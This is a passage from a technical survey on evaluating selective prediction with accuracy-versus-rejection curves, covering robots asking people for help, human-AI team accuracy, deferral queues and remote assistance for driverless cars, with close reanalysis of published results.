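Researchers who estimate a value for every pixel, such as its distance, use the same kind of graph but call it a *sparsification curve*. It shows the average error of the remaining pixels as the least certain ones are removed. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026), a paper on measuring motion between video frames, plots the share of pixels removed on the horizontal axis. At each level, the researchers subtract the error that would remain if pixels were removed in perfect order. The area under the resulting line measures how far the uncertainty estimates are from perfect, and the paper calls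 this area the canonical measure of their quality.

Some recent curves are close to that limit. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) tested a model that estimates depth from two cameras. The model produced ten estimates for each of 100 scenes, and the researchers used the spread of the estimates at each pixel as the measure of uncertainty. The average error was 0.146 pixels overall and 0.008 in the most certain half, where a perfect ordering by error would have given 0.005. About 97% of the total error was therefore in the half that the system would reject.

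A robot may still need the rejected half of the pixels. The model's uncertainty was five times as high at the edges of objects as inside them, so the rejected pixels probably include many of the edges that a robot must steer around. The curve weights every pixel equally, whether it shows the middle of a wall or the edge of a post.

Other results are further from perfect. *Con-DSO* (2026) describes a system that tracks a camera's movement using colour and depth images. The system's two uncertainty estimates averaged 74.2% and 75.4% over five data sets, on a scale where random removal scores 0% and perfect removal scores 100%.

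*GeoCond* (2026) used the curve on pairs of images, with the error in the estimated camera position on the vertical axis. A trained reliability score reduced the error much faster than the original model's confidence did. On two standard benchmarks, however, the trained score did slightly worse than a simple cue, predicted parallax, which is how far objects should appear to shift between the two views. The researchers conclude that their score is most useful in harder settings where several cues matter, such as those with many images. A plot for a new score should therefore include simple alternatives as well as the chance and perfect orderings.

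### Curves for whole tasks

A robot can misread many pixels and still reach its goal, so a curve over whole tasks is closer to what its owner wants to know than a curve over pixels. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) drew such curves for simulated robots that followed written instructions to find an object. Language models controlled the robots, with up to 300 tasks per model. With GPT-4o in control, the average area between the curve and the perfect one was 0.0024 for the paper's score, 0.19 for a score based on how varied the robot's actions were, and 0.28 for random scores.

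This near-perfect result owes a lot to the confidence score being calculated after the run, from much of the same information that defined success. A task counted as a success if the robot ended within one metre of the object. A quarter of the score depended on how much of the initial distance the robot had covered by the end, and other parts also used its distance from the object throughout the task. Such a curve can help sort completed runs, but it doesn't show how well the robot could have decided whether to start, or when to stop. Darabi and colleagues describe a controller that would use a running version of the score to recover or halt, but they didn't study how well recovery would work.

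The same study shows that a perfect ordering can do little for a weak system. GPT-4o succeeded on 16.7% of the longest tasks, so it would have to reject five in six to avoid every failure, even if it knew in advance which ones it would fail.

Studies of robot arms often report detection rates instead of a curve. Many of these arms run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the early part of a task to predict whether such a robot will fail. It caught 71% of failures and gave false alarms on 12.5% of successes.

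Placing these rates on the curve requires knowing the share of runs that failed. *VLA-Scope* also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, the rates and the F1 score imply that about 46% of the test runs failed. Stopping every flagged run would then reject about 40% of runs and raise accuracy from 54% to 78%. At the same rejection rate, a method that ranked every failed run as riskier than every successful one would reach 89%.

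When the risk is checked also matters. In one of the misses, the predicted risk after 60 steps was 42%, and nothing looked wrong. The robot then hardly moved from about step 68 to step 180 and ran out of time. A later check might have caught the failure, but it would have saved less time. An ordinary accuracy versus rejection curve doesn't show this trade-off between accurate and early detection. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes a measure of it.

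*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) avoids the timing problem by deciding before the robot moves. On one set of simulated tasks, its method rejected 79.7% of those that would fail and allowed 87.6% of those that would succeed. At these rates, if one task in ten would fail, the method would reject 19% of tasks and raise accuracy from 90% to 97.5% on the rest. If half would fail, it would reject 46% and raise accuracy from 50% to 81%. Whether the same detection rates are acceptable in a factory could therefore depend on how often its tasks fail.

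### Using predicted risk without rejecting the task

Several recent systems use a risk score to change what the robot does, as the route planner did, instead of declining the task:

- Wang, Guo and Shi (2026), in *AlpaSafe*, use predicted risks of collision and of leaving the road to choose among a self-driving car's possible paths.
- *DroneDiffusion* (2026) gives a drone's planner a map of which pixels are unreliable, for example because of lens flare or glass, so the planner doesn't have to discard the whole image.
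- Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, make a robot arm retreat to a recent safe position and try again when the predicted risk is high. In tests on 24 simulated and three real tasks, this reduced hazards such as collisions and dropped objects by roughly 70% without lowering the success rate.

An accuracy versus rejection curve would not show the benefit of these systems finding a safer way to do the same task, because their rejection rate stays at zero. It can still show whether the underlying risk score ranks dangerous situations correctly.

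That test depends on what counts as a failure. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) argue that a perception error matters only if it makes the car's planned movement more dangerous. A large mistake about a parked car behind the vehicle may be harmless, while a small mistake about a cyclist's position may not be. A curve based on perception accuracy would still reward a system for rejecting the mistake about the parked car first. Their risk estimate had twice the F1 score of the best existing method at deciding when to trigger a safety manoeuvre.

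Risk scores can also help testers find failures. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), selecting driving images by estimated risk raised the discovery of critical failures in a pedestrian detector from 34.0% to 98.5%. Images selected this way are harder than those from ordinary driving, so engineers would have to reweight them before using them to draw a curve for ordinary driving.

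## What do they show when a robot asks a person for help?

A robot that asks for help can succeed much more often than one that never asks, and some methods of deciding when to ask need far fewer questions than others. The curves are harder to interpret than those for vision systems because the success rate may include work done by the person, and an answer given early in a task can change how well the robot does later.

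### What the axes mean now

When the robot hands every rejected task to a person, the rejection rate is the *help rate*, and coverage is the robot's autonomy, the share of tasks it does alone. If the factory robot asks for help with three bins in ten, its help rate is 30% and its autonomy is 70%.

The vertical axis can change as well. Engineers can still plot accuracy on the lifts that the robot makes alone, or they can plot success over all lifts, including the person's. If the person never drops a bin, the ten-lift example gives these figures:

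| Help rate | Lifts the robot makes alone | Accuracy on those lifts | Success over all ten lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Success over all lifts never falls as the help rate rises, because a perfect helper can only replace failures with successes. Asking for help at random would also raise success, as with the prediction rejection curve in the second chapter. Asking about three random bins would raise it to 0.79 on average, so only the further rise from 0.79 to 0.90 is due to good self-assessment.

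For tasks with several steps, the help rate also depends on whether engineers count steps or tasks. A robot that asks on 5% of steps, independently of each other, asks at least once in 40% of ten-step tasks. The per-step rate measures how much answering the person does, and the per-task rate measures how often someone has to be available.

### When help also teaches

Norton and colleagues cite *Human-Guided Object Mapping for Task Transfer* (Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz, 2018) for the trade-off between accuracy and help. In that paper, a robot has learned a task with one set of objects and must repeat it with another, so it has to work out which new object replaces each old one. The right replacement depends on the task, because two objects that are interchangeable in one task may have different uses in another.

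In *Abstraction in data-sparse task transfer* (Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz, 2021), a teacher indicates the next object to use, and the robot infers which feature of the objects determines the match. The robot then predicts the remaining matches and finishes the task alone.

Suppose the factory robot learned to pick up a short silver screw first. The new parts include a short black screw and a long silver one. If the teacher points to the short black screw, the robot can infer that length matters and colour doesn't, and match the other parts by length. If the new parts were a short silver screw and a long black one, and the teacher pointed to the short silver screw, the robot couldn't tell whether length or colour mattered and would need more help.

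An earlier study of this approach, *Situated Mapping for Transfer Learning*, reports how much help a robot needed in two physical tasks. It needed help with the first of 14 steps (7%) in a sorting task and the first five of 12 steps (42%) in an assembly task. Two tasks are too few to estimate how much help a robot typically needs, but they show that the amount can vary widely.

These counts don't show how a robot could determine when it has had enough help. Fitzgerald's doctoral thesis, *Human-Guided Task Transfer for Interactive Robots* (2020), addresses this problem with a method that uses the robot's confidence to limit its requests. The thesis also examines the effect of noisy feedback from the teacher.

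An ordinary rejection curve can't represent this kind of learning. Suppose a robot without help matches objects by the wrong feature and gets 4 of 14 steps right. If it fails the first step and engineers exclude that step, they calculate an accuracy of 4 out of 13, or 31%. But if the teacher's help on that step reveals the right feature, the robot may get all 13 remaining steps right.

The timing of the help matters too. Help on the last step would give the same help rate of 1 in 14 without improving any other step in that run. Engineers therefore have to rerun the task for each amount and timing of help, instead of calculating the whole curve from one set of results. A robot that asks only when its confidence is low may ask too late, because it can learn something useful by asking early.

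Some help also takes more effort to give. The 2021 paper tests this in a separate experiment, in which a robot set a plate between a cup and a utensil. When the researchers only moved the original objects, the robot needed no extra information. When they replaced the objects, they had to specify by hand which new object matched which old one. When they also rotated the scene, they had to specify the plate's position relative to the objects as well, and the robot still failed in three of ten trials. A help rate that counts each request once would count pointing at a cup the same as specifying a position.

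### Asking when several actions are plausible

A robot may be able to perform every possible action and still not know which one the person wants. For example, if one bin holds vegetables, another holds toys and a third holds orange objects, a carrot could go in the vegetable bin or the orange bin.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. The robot scores the possible actions and keeps those above a threshold. It acts if one action remains and asks if several do. KnowNo sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which is related to the methods in the fourth chapter, so that the remaining actions include the right one in a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks.

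Raising this threshold first leads to fewer questions, then to more tasks on which the robot stops without asking, whereas raising the threshold in earlier chapters made the robot reject more. Suppose three actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, two actions remain and the robot asks for help. At 0.5, only one remains and the robot acts. At 0.7, none remain, so the robot stops.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents RCIP, a method that limits both the rate of wrong actions and the help rate. RCIP first predicts what the person might want and then finds the best action for each possibility. If "vegetables" and "produce" lead to the same bin, RCIP treats them as one action, so the robot doesn't ask which one the person meant.

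RCIP adjusts the threshold and the temperature of the scores together. Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures on 400 test situations. Using Learn then Test, they calculated one p-value for the limit on wrong actions and another for the limit on asking for help. They judged each setting by the larger of the two, so a setting passes only if the evidence is strong enough for both limits. For tasks with a single step, every setting that passes meets both limits with 99% confidence.

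The guarantee on help is weaker for tasks with several steps. A wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike those in the test, and it may then ask for help more often. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the limit on wrong actions to the limit on help. If the factory allows wrong actions in 15% of tasks and wants to guarantee a help rate of at most 40%, the engineers need settings that keep help below 25% in the test.

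### How much help the joint method saved

Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo in four settings. They aimed for 85% success in the two simulations and 75% in the two tests with real robot arms.

| Test | Success without asking | KnowNo: success, help rate | RCIP: success, help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles choosing among five narrow hallways, simulated | 59% | 87%, 58% | 86%, 27% |
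| Robot moving around a person at home, simulated | 61% | 88%, 58% | 86%, 0% |
| Sorting household objects over six steps, one arm | 58% | 75%, 98% | 76%, 87% |
| Putting an object in the intended bin, two arms | 40% | 75%, 93% | 75%, 85% |

In the hallway test, RCIP asked for help less than half as often as KnowNo, with nearly the same success rate. The reductions were much smaller with real robot arms, at 11 and 8 percentage points, and the robots still asked for help in most tasks.

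The 0% in the second row is hard to explain. A robot that asks no questions has to follow its own first choice, which gave only 61% success. Changing the temperature can alter the first choice when several intentions lead to the same action, but a gain of 25 points would be surprising. This row is therefore weak evidence of how much RCIP reduces requests for help.

In RCIP's success rates, "success" most likely means that the right action was among those the robot kept, whatever happened after it asked for help. In the two-arm test, the robot asked in 85% of tasks but succeeded in only 75%, so at least 10% of tasks counted as failures even though it had asked. Under RCIP's rules, the person answers by revealing what they want and the robot then does the right thing, so those tasks would have counted as successes if the rate measured the final outcome.

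The published figures show that RCIP asks for help less than KnowNo when both methods keep the right action equally often. They don't show that RCIP would succeed as often with less help. If every question led to the right action, RCIP's success in the two-arm test would be between 85% and 100% and KnowNo's between 93% and 100%, so either could be higher.

The same definition explains why a simpler rule did well in that test. Under this rule, the robot keeps every action and asks for help whenever its overall uncertainty is high, so each question automatically counts as a success. The rule had 94% success with a help rate of 88%, better than KnowNo on both measures.

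Lidard and colleagues also had the two arms carry out the chosen actions in 30 trials. RCIP succeeded in 67% and KnowNo in 60%, a difference of only two trials. The guarantee covers the choice of action, so the arm can still drop the object.

### When no threshold satisfies both limits

Sometimes no setting meets both limits. In the hallway test, Lidard and colleagues found fewer acceptable settings as they tightened the limits, and eventually none. The right response depends on the cause, and the ten-lift example can help distinguish the possible causes.

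Suppose the factory allows failures on at most 10% of all lifts and a help rate of at most 20%. With its current confidence score, the robot reaches only 80% success at a 20% help rate, so no threshold meets both limits. A score that ordered the lifts perfectly would avoid two of the three failures and reach 90%, so the limits are achievable in principle. The engineers could try to improve the score.

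If the factory allows failures on only 5% of lifts, a better score won't be enough. The robot fails three lifts in ten when it works alone, and two questions can prevent at most two of those failures, which leaves at least one in ten. In general, the permitted failure and help rates must add up to at least the robot's failure rate without help. Here they add up to 25%, which is less than 30%, so the factory has to relax a limit or get a robot that is better at lifting.

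A third possibility is that an acceptable threshold exists but the test is too small to confirm it. By the exact formula in the fourth chapter, showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 15% requires at most 43 failures in 400 tasks, or about 11%. Searching many settings makes the requirement stricter. A threshold with a true failure rate of 13% would meet the 15% limit but usually fail the test. More test data could solve this problem without any change to the robot.

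For tasks with several steps, the extra allowance for wrong actions can also use up the whole help limit. If both limits are 15%, the engineers would have to look for settings with a help rate of zero, which this method cannot confirm with any finite test.

Lidard and colleagues show how much a better predictor can help. They repeated the hallway test with three predictors of the other driver's intentions, aiming for the same success rate each time:

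| Predictor | Success without asking | Success with RCIP | Help rate with RCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 86% | 27% |
| Second | 68% | 87% | 4% |
| Third | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A 10% limit on the help rate would rule out the first predictor's result but allow the other two. The 4% probably refers to steps, since asking in 4% of runs couldn't rescue another 19% of them. Each run had ten predictions, so 4% of steps would be about 40 questions per 100 runs, which could be enough to rescue those 19. The paper gives the same percentage for steps and whole runs, so its help rates are better for comparing methods than for planning how many people a site needs.

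### Learning when to ask

If a robot is stuck and the person can't help either, asking only takes up time, so a low chance of success isn't always a good reason to ask. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take this into account while it explored an unfamiliar area. When the robot sent an alert, a human operator could place a waypoint on its map to guide it past the problem.

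The fixed rule in the comparison sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, or if the explored area didn't grow for 10 seconds. The learned policy used the robot's recent movements, its exploration progress, a map of its surroundings and the time since its last alert. During training, the same network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be.

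Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on records of 134 simulated runs. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new area the robot then explored. An alert followed by an unhelpful intervention lost 1 point, as did an alert that the operator ignored while the robot made progress anyway. These points play a similar role to C, the cost of a failure, in the third chapter.

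The researchers then tested four policies on new simulated maps, with simulated operators based on the behaviour of experts and novices. The table shows the average area the robot explored in each run, and the area it added in the ten seconds after an alert.

| Policy | Area with expert help | Area with novice help | Added after an alert, expert | Added after an alert, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
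| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 190 m² | 7.1 m² | 5.3 m² |
| Fixed limits on the two predictions | 219 m² | 205 m² | 9.4 m² | 6.9 m² |
| LinUCB, a simpler learning method | 224 m² | 206 m² | 9.9 m² | 8.0 m² |
| Full learned policy | 232 m² | 217 m² | 15.0 m² | 12.0 m² |

The policy in the second row still uses fixed thresholds. The robot asks for help when its predicted progress on its own is below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help is above 0.2. Replacing the movement rule with these limits achieved nearly 60% of the full policy's gain in explored area. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better information about when help is useful, and only part of it from dropping fixed thresholds.

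A robot that makes progress after alerting a person might have recovered without help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations both with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with the intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). This comparison directly measures the benefit of asking for help, which a list of the robot's failures can't do.

They also tested the policy with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In the session without alerts, people could still intervene whenever they noticed a problem.

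| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Average number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and further progress | none | 47% | 63% |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule and sent 37% fewer alerts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 useful and 4 unproductive alerts per session with the learned policy, compared with 8 useful and 9 unproductive alerts with the fixed rule. Most of the reduction therefore came from unproductive alerts. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned policy.

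Jiang and colleagues report a larger advantage in area explored per alert, 73 m² against 50 m². This measure divides the total area explored in a session by the number of alerts, so a robot could improve its figure by asking for help less often, without exploring more. The total area and the number of alerts are more informative when read together.

The learned policy explored more area with fewer alerts than the fixed rule, but each policy provides only one point on a graph of area against alerts. Jiang and colleagues tuned the fixed rule on separate simulated runs, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, if the rule had waited 20 seconds instead of 12, it might have sent about 11 alerts outdoors, and the study doesn't show how much area the robot would then have explored.

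Unlike RCIP, the learned policy also has no guaranteed limit on its help rate. It estimates the value of asking for help and the value of continuing alone, then picks the option with the higher value. Engineers could draw a curve for it by varying how much higher the value of asking must be before the robot asks. A larger margin would mean fewer requests, and they could compare the two policies at the same number of requests without retraining.

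## What changes when the person also errs and has limited time?

When a person does the tasks that a robot rejects, the goal is a high success rate over all tasks, including the person's. Accuracy on accepted tasks is then the wrong target, because the robot can raise it by handing over tasks that the person fails. The person's time also matters, because some tasks are left undone if requests arrive faster than the person can handle them.

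### The accuracy of the whole team

Let A be the accuracy on accepted tasks at a rejection rate r, and h the person's accuracy on the rejected tasks. Then

team accuracy = (1 − r) × A + r × h.

The previous chapter's table of success over all ten lifts was for a person who never drops a bin, so h was 1. The next table is for two less reliable people.

| Rejection rate | Accuracy on accepted lifts | Team accuracy if h = 0.9 | Team accuracy if h = 0.6 |
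|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | **0.78** |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | **0.94** | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 1 | none accepted | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a person who is right 90% of the time, the team does best at r = 0.6. Its accuracy is then 94%, compared with 90% for the person alone and 70% for the robot alone. With a person who is right 60% of the time, the team does best at r = 0.3, where its accuracy is 78%. If the factory required 90% accuracy on accepted lifts, the engineers would choose r = 0.6 for both people, and the team with the less accurate person would drop more bins than it needed to.

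The engineers can also work out how good the person must be to justify more requests. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 hands the person two more lifts, one of which the robot would have completed, so the change is worthwhile if h is above 1/2. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 hands over three more, two of which the robot would have completed, so h must be above 2/3.

These limits correspond to the penalties of 1 and 2 at which the best rate changed in the third chapter. If a dropped bin is equally bad whoever drops it, the break-even chance C / (1 + C) is h, so the robot should attempt a lift when it is more likely than the person to succeed. The factory can then measure h instead of debating C. If the person's time has a cost, the robot should attempt somewhat riskier lifts. For example, if a manual lift costs a tenth of what a successful lift is worth, a robot with a 90% accurate helper should attempt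 any lift with more than an 80% chance of success.

### When hard tasks are hard for people too

The table assumes the person is equally good at every lift. Heavy or awkward bins may be difficult for both the robot and the person, and a good confidence score rejects those bins.

Suppose the person succeeds 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on the seven lifts the robot manages and 69% of the time on the three it drops. At r = 0.6, the person receives three lifts of each kind and succeeds at 84% of them on average. Team accuracy is therefore 0.90 instead of 0.94, almost the same as if the person did everything, though the robot still does four of the ten lifts.

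Engineers who put the person's overall accuracy into the formula would miss this. They need to measure h on the tasks that the robot would reject at each rejection rate they are considering, because the mix of rejected tasks changes with the rate.

### A curve that includes the doctor

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, used a joint risk-coverage curve to assess software and doctors working together on ovarian tumours. They point out that an ordinary risk-coverage curve leaves out the patients the software rejects, so it can make rejecting every patient look best. Their joint curve adds the software's mistakes on the patients it accepts to the doctors' mistakes on the rest, then divides by the total number of patients, which gives one minus team accuracy.

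The joint curve equals the software's error rate at full coverage and the doctors' error rate at zero coverage. If cases were ranked at random, the curve would be a straight line between these two points. In the factory example with h = 0.9, random ranking would give a team accuracy of 0.82 at r = 0.6, so the further rise to 0.94 comes from the robot's self-assessment.

The researchers had 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. Tissue examination provided the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors made about 14 assessments per case, so the researchers could measure how well doctors did on the patients who were difficult for the software. Doctors also made more mistakes on those patients, but fewer than the software did.

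Konuk and colleagues tested seven ways of training a classifier or estimating its certainty. Every combination of software and doctors, at its best rejection rate, did better than either alone. On images from types of ultrasound machine not in the training data, the combination raised the F1 score for detecting cancer by about 4% while using 75% less of the doctors' time. Referring more patients to doctors beyond a certain point made the results worse.

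The point at which the F1 score peaked varied widely between methods. With one method, it peaked when doctors saw 40% of patients, and with temperature scaling, when they saw 5%. The main test set had only 278 patients, so 5% is about 14 people, and chance may have moved some of the peaks. Temperature scaling also had the highest peak score. But when there are only two possible diagnoses, changing the temperature can't alter the order in which the software rejects single images, so the method's lead over the unadjusted classifier is probably noise or a side effect of combining several images of each patient.

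In their reply to the paper's reviewers, the researchers report that a threshold chosen on separate patients from the same hospitals came close to the best result on the test set. At two hospitals left out of training, the threshold sent too few patients to doctors, although doctors and software together still did better than either alone. Experts' F1 scores were on average 5 points higher than those of less experienced doctors, so the researchers advise setting the threshold with doctors whose experience is similar to that of the eventual users.

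One reviewer objected that few projects can collect a human answer for every test case. Engineers can manage with fewer answers by ruling out high rejection rates first. If a hospital would never refer more than 40% of patients, doctors need to assess only the 40% that the software is least certain about.

The doctors in this study also worked without seeing the software's answer, and seeing it could change how they work. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, gave people automated suggestions for identifying vehicle types. Suggestions that were right 90% of the time made people faster and lowered their reported workload, but this benefit disappeared at about 55% reliability. The suggestions did not improve overall accuracy. A hospital that shows doctors the software's answer might therefore save time without raising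 h.

### Review between two thresholds

For yes-or-no questions, software can apply two thresholds to its estimated probability p that the answer is yes. It answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and a person reviews the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement for a fixed review budget, assuming that p is calibrated and the reviewer never errs.

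Without review, the software's chance of a mistake is p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that chance, so review is most valuable at p = 0.5. To maximise accuracy, the person should review the cases closest to 0.5, which are those where the software's confidence in its answer falls below a single threshold.

Murić and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. When yes and no were equally common, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 score of about 0.93. More review kept improving F1, but by less and less.

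With a perfect reviewer, extra review never does harm. With a reviewer who is right with probability h, it helps only if h is higher than the software's own chance of being right. For h = 0.9, that means scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Applying this to the same distribution of scores gives the following accuracy over all cases:

| Share of cases reviewed | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer right 90% of the time |
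|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| 40% | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| 51% | 97.2% | 92.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Accuracy stops improving once the less reliable reviewer has checked 51% of cases, and extra review probably stops being worth the effort well before that. Reviewing the first 20% of cases adds 2.8 percentage points, the next 20% adds about 1, and the 11% after that adds about 0.1.

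The amount of review needed also depends heavily on the choice of measure. In Murić and Minton's simulations, software whose scores were mostly near 0 needed much more review to reach a given F1 score than software whose scores were mostly near 1. This happens because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. Murić and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but the two sets of scores are mirror images, and a score of 0.05 is as confident a "no" as 0.95 is a "yes". Accuracy would therefore be the same for both at every review budget.

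### How many requests a person can handle

To calculate the person's workload from a rejection rate, engineers need to know how many tasks arrive. Suppose 40 bins arrive each hour and the person needs four minutes for each rejected one. At r = 0.3, the robot makes 12 requests an hour, which take 48 minutes. At r = 0.6, it makes 24 requests, which would take 96 minutes. The person can keep up with a rejection rate of at most 0.375, which is below the best rate for a 90% accurate helper.

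Rejection rates just below the limit cause long delays because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely around an average of four minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about a minute and a half at r = 0.1 and 16 minutes at r = 0.3, which is 11 times the wait for three times the requests.

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that can answer questions or refer them to a queue for experts, who are assumed to be always right. The system should refer a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the loss from adding one more question to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes later. As the backlog grows, the best threshold therefore falls, and the system refers only its less reliable answers.

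In the paper's main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. By the paper's formula, the system should never refer an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. With instant reviews, that limit would be 75%.

These thresholds apply to the true chance of being right, which the system has to learn from the experts' answers. On a set of medical exam questions, the two main language models gave the same answer in all 20 attempts at some questions, yet only 79% and 68% of those answers were correct. Treating agreement as a true probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. Learning is difficult because the system gets feedback on an answer only if it refers the question. If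 it starts accepting a type of answer too early, it stops collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake.

People may also become less accurate as they handle more requests. In the factory example, r = 0.6 is better than r = 0.3 for a 90% accurate helper, but not if the extra lifts tire the person so much that h falls below 78%. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated helpers who improve briefly and then get worse with each case. On one set of photographs, the helpers' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and then fell towards 40% to 50%.

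A method that counted the helper's cases generally had higher team accuracy at the same coverage than methods that ignored fatigue. This shows that the count is useful if people tire as the simulation assumes. The study didn't measure fatigue in real helpers, and its simulated helpers couldn't recover by taking a break.

### Delays and mistakes in a robotaxi service

Requests can also arrive together because one event affects many robots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

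Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. An accuracy versus rejection curve shows how many tasks the system rejects but not when, so it wouldn't reveal whether too many requests arrive together. After a power cut, the company began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. If the information makes the cars' decisions more reliable, this should reduce requests without requiring them to accept more risk.

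A helper can also turn a correct rejection into a failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, though there was no crash. The car was right to ask. This case would count as a failure in team accuracy but not as an error in a curve for the car alone.

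Outsiders can't calculate team accuracy for driverless vehicles with remote staff. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, seven companies developing these vehicles all declined to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Some gave average one-way signal delays, ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, but these figures exclude the time a request waits for a person.

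### How requests affect trust

A supervisor who doesn't trust a robot may interrupt tasks that it would have completed. The supervisor then does extra work that the robot didn't request and that its rejection rate doesn't include. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a study of this with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot could attempt each object or ask the supervisor to operate its arm, and the supervisor could interrupt any attempt.

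The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the supervisor interrupted. The team lost 4 points when the robot failed. Working alone, the robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had obstacles in the way.

In the first experiment, the robot asked for help at random. The researchers fitted a model to data from 33 people, who each completed 71 trials. In the model, each person's trust is either high or low and affects how often they interrupt the robot. With hard objects, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low.

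Asking for help with a hard object may restore trust, but the evidence is weak. The model's estimated chance of low trust becoming high after such a request was 13%, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so there may be no effect. After a success with a hard object, the estimated chance was 64%, with an uncertainty of 27 points.

The researchers used this model to calculate when the robot should ask. It should never ask about easy objects, and should ask about hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The scoring rule alone nearly explains this threshold. An attempt at a hard object earns 1.25 points on average if it is not interrupted. With the chance of interruption included, the average is about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low. Asking always earns 1 point, so the two choices are equal when the probability of high trust is about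 0.73. The robot's rule for asking therefore seems to depend mainly on avoiding interruptions, and hardly at all on whether requests build trust.

The second experiment compared this rule with a robot that never asked for help. The researchers analysed data from 18 new participants, who worked with both robots in random order for 40 trials each. The median score was 84 points with the trust-based rule and 69 without it. Participants also reported more trust after working with the robot that used the rule, with an average survey score of 50.7 against 44.9.

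The experiment didn't include a robot that always asked for help with hard objects. By the researchers' estimates, such a robot would earn about 56 points from 20 easy attempts and another 20 points from 20 requests for help, for a total of about 76. Roughly half of the 15-point improvement could therefore have come from asking for help, without any estimate of trust.

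## How are the curves used for software agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a job step by step, such as by searching files, running code or filling in records. Developers can use an accuracy versus rejection curve to decide which of the agent's jobs or actions a person should check. In recent tests, rejecting an agent's least confident work usually raised accuracy on the remaining work, but the confidence scores were often too high, too coarse or too weakly related to success to set a strict threshold. Apart from one incident, the evidence in this chapter comes from benchmarks, not from agents in everyday use.

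### What an agent can reject

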